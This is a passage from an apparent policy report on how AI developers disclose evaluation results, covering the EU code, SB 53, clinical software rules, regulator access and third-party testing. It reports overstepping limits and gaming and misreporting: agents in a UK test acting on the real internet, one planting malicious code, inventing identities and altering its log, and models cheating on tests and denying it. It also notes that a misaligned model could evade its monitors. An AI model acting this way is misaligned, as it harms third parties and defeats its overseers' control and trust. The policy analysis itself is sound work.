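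The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

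Around the time they release a model, signatories send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how they assessed the model's risks, what they found and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more samples.

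This is much closer to what a reviewer needs than California's summaries. With the samples, an official can check whether the developer set sensible tasks and graded the answers fairly. Five samples are too few to verify a score, though, and an official who sees only the final evaluation wouldn't know about discarded runs. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test models in most cases.

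Developers have to make almost none of this public. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details. Developers must separately give technical documentation to companies that build products on their models, such as customer-service tools, so that those companies understand what the models can and can't do. The companies' customers have no right to that information.

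### Clinical software

Hospitals in the United States mostly buy record software that the federal health department has certified, partly because Medicare pays them less if they don't use it. Since January 2025, a rule adopted in 2024 has required vendors of certified software to give users much more information about the predictive tools that the vendors themselves supply as part of it.

Users must be able to look up 31 facts about each tool. These include its purpose, the uses the vendor warns against, the data used to build it, the inputs it relies on, how the vendor checked it for fairness and how often the vendor updates it. The vendor must also report the tool's accuracy on data similar to the data used to build it. For external validation, the list covers who tested the tool, in what setting, and how accurate and fair it was.

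Vendors don't have to run an external validation, however. If they have no such results, they can mark the entry as unavailable, so a hospital at least learns that no outside result is available. But the rule doesn't make vendors list every test they ran, so a vendor with one good result and one bad one might show only the good one.

Vendors show these details, often called "model cards", to users but have to publish only a summary of how they manage the tools' risks, so outside researchers gain little. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the model card requirement as part of a wider effort to deregulate health software. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the requirement would end only if the department issues a final rule.

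The FDA has a separate system for software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Most AI devices that need FDA review reach the market because the company shows they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The company gives the FDA its evidence and either writes a summary for the FDA to publish, which is the usual choice, or promises to supply the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks.

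The summary must describe performance tests only if the FDA's decision relied on them, which helps explain why so many summaries for AI devices report no clinical study. Companies write a more detailed summary for the riskiest devices, which need full approval. In either case, the FDA sees more information than the hospital that buys the device.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI would give European deployers more information. Developers would have to supply instructions that state a system's accuracy, how they measured it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. Such instructions could reveal a stroke model's weakness with patients who use interpreters. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical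 devices.

### How the rules apply to the earlier cases

Computing thresholds exclude more models than one might expect. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. The smaller of Meta's two released Llama 4 models uses 17 billion parameters at a time, and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens:

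6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴

Training Llama 4 took about a twenty-fifth of the computing needed to reach California's threshold and less than half of that needed to reach the EU's, not counting the computing for a larger model that helped to train it. DeepSeek's R1 probably falls below both thresholds too, but neither threshold measures how dangerous a model is.

SB 53 applies whenever outsiders can use a new frontier model, even if the developer calls it "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is less clear whether the law required a separate disclosure for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released after the law took effect. If Pro was the same model with more computation, OpenAI could argue that it was neither new nor substantially modified, and that the Thinking card covered it. Each large developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial.

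The table shows what each rule would have revealed if it had applied at the time. It assumes that the Google and xAI models passed the computing thresholds.

| Earlier case | Closest rule | What would have come out |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | US health-record certification | Users would have seen details of its data and testing; researchers would not |
| Pieces' hallucination rate | None of these; Texas used consumer-protection law | Only what the settlement required |
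| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card | SB 53 | A public summary of risk results on release day |
| Grok 4's delayed results | SB 53 and the EU code | A public summary at launch; fuller results for the AI Office |
| Llama 4's missing scores | Probably none | Nothing |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's missing results | SB 53, if Pro was a substantial modification | A public summary of its own results |
| o3's two mathematics scores; Meta's 27 variants | None | Nothing |
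| The cryptography findings | SB 53's internal-use duty, if OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the risk | A confidential summary for California |
| The Hugging Face attack | None, unless California widens its definition of an incident | Nothing |

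## Should developers be compelled to publish their results?

No AI law yet requires developers to tell the public how many questions a test had or how often they ran it. Supporters of compelled publication want that kind of detail made public. They give several reasons, each of which calls for a different amount of detail.

### What publication would achieve

A deployer that has a vendor's full results can choose a better system and set it up better. Suppose a hospital screens 200 patients a day, 10 of whom have sepsis, and its nurses have time to check 20 alerts. The vendor's results show 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity at one threshold, and 40% and 93% at a higher one. The lower threshold would produce about 38 alerts a day, 6 of them correct, but the nurses couldn't check them all. The higher one would produce about 17, 4 of them correct. The hospital can choose the higher threshold,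 hire more nurses or look for another product.

A vendor could give customers these figures in confidence, as Epic did with some of its own, but publication would also let hospitals compare products before signing a contract. California's attorney general made a similar argument when defending the state's training data disclosure law before an appellate court, saying that facts about training data help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

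The other reasons concern science more than consumer choice. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so much more concrete evidence is needed first. She argues that companies and outside investigators should publish as much of it as they can, which she calls "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that an investigator wasn't lying, but they could assess the investigator's judgment calls for themselves.

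One benefit is that outside scientists could test a company's reasoning. A catastrophe would harm them as much as the company's employees, but they gain much less from fast progress. Cotra expects standards written with their help to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Reed and colleagues, working outside Google, have already made a small improvement to its analysis by adding the expert scores missing from its biology results.

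Publication could also help rival developers learn safety methods from one another. Cotra reports that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private, so they learn mostly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read other companies' system cards for help with practical problems like monitoring, but the cards rarely go into enough detail. In their proposal on internal models, Charnock and colleagues add that a company may improve its practices when a competitor publicly shows better ones.

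Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether its investigation was thorough or lenient. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra admits that this fell short of full transparency, though she thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can.

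Her essay is mainly an argument about scientific norms. It supports a legal duty only if companies won't follow those norms voluntarily, and their record with system cards suggests that some won't.

### Who wants a binding law

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set and enforce safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that would leave states free to go further.

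The coalition welcomed companies' voluntary promises of transparency but thought these promises would keep falling short without binding federal standards. A publication law alone would not stop a company from releasing a model after publishing an alarming result about it. The letter's request for "transparent" evaluations did not specify what developers should publish, so it gives only general support to mandatory disclosure.

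Cotra also wants enforceable standards eventually, but she doubts that anyone knows enough to write good ones yet. Congress could require publication first and let regulators base standards on what they learn from it, much as California's lawmakers intended. But developers might build dangerous models before the standards are in place.

### One result at four levels of detail

Most objections to publication apply to some levels of detail and not to others. Take an invented model, K, whose developer has tested it on questions about why virology experiments fail. The developer could publish only a verdict:

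> Model K is below our threshold for biological risk.

A reader learns that the developer ran a test and was satisfied with the result, which tells an attacker almost nothing. The main risk is false reassurance, because K may have narrowly missed the threshold, or the threshold may be far too high.

> Model K answered 58% of the questions correctly. Our threshold is 60%.

Readers can now see that K came close to the threshold and that the developer's next model will probably cross it. The score might attract someone looking for a capable model. But readers still can't tell whether chance explains the 2-point gap, or whether K's safeguards were blocking some of its answers.

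> We asked K 150 questions five times each, using the version we later released, with safeguards off and no internet access. K averaged 58%, with a margin of error of 8 points, and answered 71% of the questions correctly at least once. Virologists averaged 41%. We fixed the threshold in advance and ran the test once.

This changes the conclusion. K's true score could be from 50% to 66%, so the test did not show that K was below the threshold. K also did better than the experts, and someone who asked it repeatedly would get more right answers, if they could tell which ones were right. From publication, competitors learn a little about how the developer tests its models, and attackers learn that K might do better with internet access, which most of them would have guessed.

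> All of the above, with the 150 questions, K's 750 answers and the grade for each answer.

A virologist can now check the grading. Suppose the automatic grader rejected 30 correct answers. Correcting those errors raises the average to 62%, which is above the threshold, so the developer's verdict was wrong. Readers of the shorter versions could not have found this out. But K's 465 correct answers are also a useful guide for anyone working with dangerous viruses, and the questions are now much less useful for testing later models.

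The third version gives readers most of what they need at little risk. It doesn't reveal the grading error, but an outside reviewer with the transcripts could report that error without publishing any answers.

### Hazards, secrets and spoiled tests

Information hazards are therefore a strong objection to publishing K's transcripts but a weak one to publishing its scores. Details of safeguards are a harder case. Charnock and colleagues warn that they could be used by attackers or by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a model might avoid being caught more easily if it had read exactly how its developer monitors it. Charnock and colleagues would share these details only with regulators and auditors.

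Even a redacted entry could occasionally reveal too much. The NSA's new encryption advice let Valsorda guess which algorithms were weak, and a law that made developers list every redacted test could supply similar clues. In rare cases, the law would therefore have to let developers say nothing about a test for a limited time.

xAI has taken the trade-secret objection to court. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains personal information. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* describes xAI's argument that this takes "fiercely protected" secrets without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Transformer's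 *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a win for xAI on this point would probably threaten other AI disclosure laws less than a win on free speech. SB 53, for one, lets developers redact trade secrets.

Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold methods than to withhold scores. Cotra hopes that rivals will learn from one another, but a method described in enough detail to copy may also be valuable enough to keep secret. Developers should find it easier to disclose techniques for monitoring a model than techniques for making it more capable, but some engineering work does both.

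Publishing questions also risks contamination, and developers can train models to do well on a known test without making them any safer. Cotra thinks outsiders already struggle to tell whether this explains companies' scores on alignment tests. These are good reasons to keep most questions private, but publishing some can help expose the problem. Suppose a developer randomly splits 200 questions in half and publishes one half. If a later model scores 80% on the public half and 50% on the private half, the 30-point gap is far larger than the roughly 13 points chance would normally allow, so readers would know to trust only the 50%.

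### Readers and small companies

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence that people ignore compulsory disclosures is a good argument against writing system cards for the general public. But Cotra's conversations suggest that researchers at rival companies do read them, and want more. The length of disclosures also depends partly on their format. The third version of K's result takes about 60 words, so a developer could report 50 tests in about 3,000 words and publish the same facts in a machine-readable file. The greater danger, which Grossman described, is that companies afraid of lawsuits will bury those facts.

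Compliance would cost small developers more relative to their size. Charnock and colleagues note that complicated tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing infrastructure, but publishing the results of a test the company has already run costs much less. California addresses the burden on small developers by exempting smaller frontier developers from reporting test results.

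That exemption would be a poor fit for clinical software. A stroke model from a company with ten employees can harm as many patients as one from a large company, and small hospitals may have no way to check it other than the developer's published results. A law could instead require a short list of basic accuracy tests for any product used on patients, and require expensive tests only from companies that can afford them.

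### Can a government compel this kind of speech?

When a law makes a company publish something, American courts treat it as a regulation of the company's speech, which the First Amendment protects. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

- **Strict scrutiny.** The government must have a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. Few laws survive.
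- **Intermediate scrutiny.** This applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **Zauderer review.** Named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, this also applies to commercial speech. The government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

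xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013. Judge Jesus Bernal chose the intermediate standard in his March ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length. He reasoned that the law gives people information for comparing products, such as whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would. Evidence might emerge that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than it needs to.

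xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the company made its case on 18 November and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Campaigners against the lawsuit told Transformer that xAI would probably lose, but that a broad ruling in its favour could undermine SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Some free-speech advocates are on California's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute argued that transparency laws help people make decisions as consumers and as citizens.

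The same appeals court gave a better indication of its thinking on 9 November, when it ruled on two California laws about climate disclosures.

| What companies had to publish | Court's provisional view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Probably constitutional | Facts about the company that matter to investors |
| Emissions by their suppliers, customers and others | Probably unconstitutional | Other people's conduct, too loosely tied to investment decisions |
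| Financial risks from climate change | Probably unconstitutional | Subjective judgments on a contested subject |

Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) reports that all three judges agreed about the risk reports, and one would have blocked both laws entirely. The court wanted evidence that disclosure works. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on studies in which requiring companies to report their own emissions reduced those emissions by 7% to 8%. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California also said it was preventing misleading speech, but the judges found too little evidence that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.

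None of these rulings concerns AI test results. They are also preliminary, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. But a developer's scores, sample sizes and model versions look much like a company's emissions figures, since they are facts the developer has measured about its own product. An AUC for hospital software is easy to connect to a sale, but a virology score is harder because the people at risk are mostly not the buyers. A state could argue that such a score matters to investors or to cautious deployers, but that argument might not persuade a court.

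Requirements to give opinions about risk are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children, because businesses had to give opinions about harmful content. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments could face the same objection. But they may be easier to defend because developers make those assessments under their own frameworks. When the court blocked a law on social media reports in 2024, it suggested that California could still make companies disclose their existing moderation policies.

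Scientific disagreement can also make a statement "controversial". Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, partly because scientists disputed the risk. A law that made K's developer publish its result of 58% on 150 questions, with five attempts at each, would be easier to defend than one that made it announce that K "could help terrorists", which would be open to the same argument. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, which would also suit scientists who want to make their own judgments.

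### What a publication law would have to settle

Lawmakers would first have to decide which tests to cover. If the law covered only completed tests, developers could avoid a bad result by not testing, so it would need a list of required tests and an agency to update it. For a hospital model, the list might include tests of its accuracy for important patient groups and of its accuracy before treatment begins. For a frontier model, it might include the main biological and cyber tests, with safeguards on and off. Developers would also have to publish the results of any other test that influenced a release decision, so that they couldn't run many private tests and report only the required ones.

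The deadline should usually be the day of release, when people begin to rely on the product. Without that deadline, developers can publish late, as xAI did by six weeks with Grok 4. Results for internal models would need a separate schedule, and findings that attackers could use immediately would need a delay. Each delay should have an end date, which the developer would have to justify extending, because an open-ended delay could easily become permanent.

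The STREAM standard already offers a format for reporting chemical and biological tests, and the third version of K's result contains most of that format's essentials. A common format would also make omissions obvious. If every card has a line for the number of attempts, readers will notice when a company leaves it blank.

Deciding who approves redactions is harder, because whoever does it has interests too. Developers know best which details are sensitive, but they may also black out embarrassing ones. A government reviewer might lack expertise or, like the NSA, have its own reasons for secrecy. If someone had to approve every redaction before release, a slow reviewer could delay both the report and the product. One compromise is for the developer to publish its redacted version on time and give the full text to an independent reviewer, who could later order the developer to restore anything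 it should not have removed.

The most obvious weakness of the third version of K's result is that readers have to take the developer's word that it set the threshold first and ran the test once. Registering tests in advance would address this. If a plan is sensitive, the developer could file a digital fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the document. When the developer later published the plan, anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. But a developer could file fingerprints of 20 plans with different thresholds and publish only the convenient one, so the registry would have to count the fingerprints and eventually make the developer account for all of them.

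Penalties for false statements must be large enough to deter them. If a false safety claim lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, and the chance of being caught is one in ten, a fine would have to exceed $500 million to make the lie unprofitable on average. California's maximum fine of $1 million would cost the company $100,000 on average, though lawsuits and lost customers could cost it much more. The penalty for withholding a required result should be at least as high as the penalty for lying, or companies will withhold bad results instead of lying about them. Honest mistakes should be treated differently, because fining companies for corrections would encourage them to leave their errors in place. OpenAI, for example, corrected a health score for GPT-6 Astra 19 days after release.

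## Would confidential access for regulators be enough?

Publishing model K's 750 answers would help people who want to work with dangerous viruses, but someone outside the company has to read the answers to find the grading errors. A regulator could read them in private, and could also examine training methods that a company doesn't want its rivals to see. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when they told the US government about weaknesses in encryption before they told the public.

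A regulator can also combine results from different developers. Suppose five vendors sell stroke models, and each tests its own on 40 stroke patients who spoke through an interpreter. Each model flags 28 of the 40 (70%), compared with 80% of stroke patients in general. With 40 patients the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so each vendor can attribute the gap to chance. A regulator that sees all five results can pool the 200 patients, which reduces the margin to about 6 points and gives good evidence that these products share a weakness.

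A public body can give every frontier model the same test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five of them for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. A developer that tested only its own model could not have known that its rivals' models had the same problem.

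### What a regulator would need

A regulator needs a legal right to the results, because a company that shares them by choice can stop when they are bad. The right has to cover the developer's own records as well as the model. If officials only test the model themselves, they get an independent score, but they don't learn whether the developer ran its own test twenty times and kept the best run.

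The regulator also needs staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and AI companies compete for the same people. Its security has to be at least as good as the companies' own, because it might keep several developers' dangerous results in one place. A thief now has to break into each company separately to get them.

A regulator that learns a model is dangerous needs the power to order a fix, a warning or a delay. Otherwise it can only ask the developer to be careful. The regulator also has to give the public some account of what it reviewed and did, so that outsiders can tell whether it is strict or lax.

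### Britain's voluntary access

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, and it is now part of the science department. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), but it has no power to demand access to a model or block a release.

AISI does publish some of its findings, including embarrassing ones. On 25 July 2026, it began a routine cybersecurity evaluation of several models. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet. AISI counted 19, of which 17 were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, invented false identities to press the maintainers into accepting it, and altered its activity record when someone questioned the code. A human reviewer rejected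 the code. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Yicai, gives these details.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and it accepted that its own choices had contributed. It published its account on 4 August, ten days after the evaluation began, and named both companies. AISI was open about what happened but did a poor job of running the test safely, since the agents contacted people who had no part in it.

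A month later, AISI lost some of its access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model although it had given similar US organisations access. Anthropic's public explanation was that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad.

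On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might therefore lose access to OpenAI's models as well. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

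A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Securing American systems first is sensible if a model can find weaknesses in government computers. The claim that the policy applied to every new model is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, though US officials may have already finished with Astra by then.

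Anthropic had good reason to cooperate with Washington. According to Jones, the US had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which raised fears that access to the most advanced models could end without warning. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI raised a further fear in Britain, that only the US government would review frontier models.

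The US soon relented. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report on 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release, and the British government confirmed this the next day. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

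A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there, so it would have lost little by refusing.

### The American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary testing framework. Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The order also cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

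The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Most of what outsiders know comes from the June order and from unnamed sources:

- The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, and the benchmarking behind that decision may be classified, according to Fortune (2026).
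- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) found no clear definition of "state of the art".
- It should set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

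Outsiders don't know whether companies have to hand over their own test results, or what happens when officials find something alarming. Leaving out open models also creates a serious gap, because a company can't take back weights it has released.

Calling the framework voluntary may understate the government's influence. The commentary on Mondaq warns that companies may feel they have to take part because refusing could harm their reputations and bring national security scrutiny. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes officials deciding which organisations could use the newest models and asking OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. Both accounts could be true, since a company may comply with a request it could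 legally refuse.

### The dispute over the records

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four federal agencies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the law that authorised the arrangement. It sued on 1 September, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework.

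*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government's first release ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list of withheld documents that came with the refusal. One record is the seven-page framework, and another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government gave several grounds for secrecy, including "grave damage to national security", confidential business information and the privacy of legal advice. In early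 November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The emails draw on the companies' customer lists, and a foreign government might learn from exact thresholds which abilities worry the US most. But a government can keep test results secret without hiding the rules of the review. An attacker would gain very little from knowing the framework's legal basis or what officials may do after a bad result.

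Protect Democracy's objection is partly about favouritism. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group supports rigorous testing but doesn't trust this administration to do it fairly in secret. Its lead lawyer told Marcus that secret terms and criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

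Neither country's arrangement meets all five conditions.

| Condition | UK AI Security Institute | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to results | No | No |
| Expert staff | Yes | The government has experts, but their role is unpublished |
| Secure handling | Agents acted against real people during a test | Rules are secret |
| Power to act | Cannot block a release | No formal licensing power, but strong informal influence |
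| Account to the public | Publishes some findings | None of the framework's text or results |

### Proposals for compulsory access

Two Senate proposals would require developers to do what they are now only asked to do. Democratic Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI safety board with access to models 45 days before release. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

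Cruz was working on a different bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer had taken precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reported that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

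The senators had published no text by mid-September. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. He said he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Klobuchar wants any agreement to make developers work with government experts who verify and test their models. Warner's 45 days would give those experts at least twice as long as the two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google have given outside testers. Regulators often don't know which tests are worth requiring, and a power to demand proof would let them leave the first choice to the developer and reject weak evidence. This would work only if they did reject weak evidence, which again depends on expert staff.

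Delay is an obvious drawback. For a company that releases a model every three months, 45 days is half the time between releases. The delay would be shorter if the board worked alongside the company's own testers, but a late change to the model might force officials to start again. Opponents of licensing can also argue that a power to block releases amounts to licensing. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, though his position may be softening, since his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

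Allen's worry about favouritism applies to a legal power too. An administration could delay a company it disliked, and the company might lose months of sales before a court ruled. But a published law with a right of appeal would give that company more protection than a private request from the White House.

Supporters of state laws have a separate reason to worry about the Cruz draft. If it overrode California's SB 53, confidential access for federal officials might replace reports that anyone can now read.

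A right of access that begins 45 days before release would also miss some of the most worrying models, because it would never apply to a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face, and the encryption findings also came from unreleased models.

### What a hospital still wouldn't know

If a regulator learns that the stroke model does badly with patients who use interpreters, those patients are no safer until the regulator makes the vendor fix the model or tells the hospital. Similarly, the FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials while doctors relied on journals that left many of them out.

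This objection is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Few chatbot users could do anything useful with a model's score on a virology test, but a regulator who saw the score could insist that the developer improve its filter. Confidential access therefore suits frontier models better than hospital software.

With either kind of product, outsiders can't see whether the regulator acted. Suppose it reviews 20 models in a year and finds serious faults in four. A strict regulator gets all four fixed before release, and a lax one does nothing. The public sees 20 releases in both cases, at least until someone gets hurt. Companies will complain about a regulator that is too strict, and under the Cruz draft they could sue. Outsiders wouldn't know enough to challenge a decision to let a model through, so officials would mostly hear that they are too strict.

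A published summary would help with this. The regulator could report that it reviewed 20 models, found serious faults in four, had three fixed and delayed one, without helping an attacker. Hospitals would also need the products' names, which California's annual report on incidents will leave out. The regulator should also have a legal right to publish, because testers who depend on a company's goodwill can't always say what they found.

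A direct warning would be more useful to deployers than a summary. For example, a regulator could tell every customer within a day that a model misses more strokes in patients who use interpreters and should not be relied on for them, without revealing a trade secret. Warnings work less well when the fault itself is the secret, as it was in the NSA's advice on encryption.

The regulator could also publish results after a delay, once the developer has added a safeguard or the model is out of date. That would suit a virology score but would be a bad rule for accuracy figures, because patients are at risk in the meantime. If a hospital treats five stroke patients a month who need interpreters, a six-month delay would expose 30 of them to a weakness the regulator already knew about.

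Someone independent would still have to check the files the regulator never publishes. A legislative committee or an inspector with security clearance could read a sample of the full files each year and report whether officials had acted on them. The law should also set the publication deadlines, because an agency can suspend a policy it sets itself, as the FDA did with its rejection letters.

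## Can third parties check developers' results?

Some outsiders have checked developers' figures without waiting for a regulator. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients, and Epoch AI tested OpenAI's released version of o3 on its own mathematics problems. Both tested products already in use, so neither could warn people before release.

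Third parties evaluate AI systems in three main ways. They can test the public product, usually without asking the developer. They can test a model before release under an agreement with the developer. Or they can do an embedded assessment, working inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What they usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
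| Test of the public product | How well the released product performs and how easily its safeguards fail | Abilities behind the safeguards; unreleased models |
| Agreed test before release | Dangerous abilities, with safeguards off if the developer allows it | How many tests the developer ran and which it discarded |
| Embedded assessment | Internal models, records and monitoring | Anything outside the agreed scope |

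Readers need to know whether the developer was involved in an evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations and marks some as partnerships with the developer and others as having no company involvement.

Tests of public products are the most independent, but they can't show what happens inside a laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting the break-ins but argues that no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, though it couldn't see what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

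### What exact replication needs

To repeat a test exactly, an outsider needs the same model version, settings (such as how long the model may reason), prompts, tools, questions and scoring rules. If any of these differs, a different score is only weak evidence that the developer's result was wrong. For example, o3 scored 59% on a virology test in one answer format and 44% in another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that results depend on the test setup as well as the model.

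Third parties can find it hard to get the same version the developer tested, because developers update and withdraw models. Charnock and colleagues argue in their January 2026 paper on external access that evaluators need to keep access to the tested version even after a newer one replaces it.

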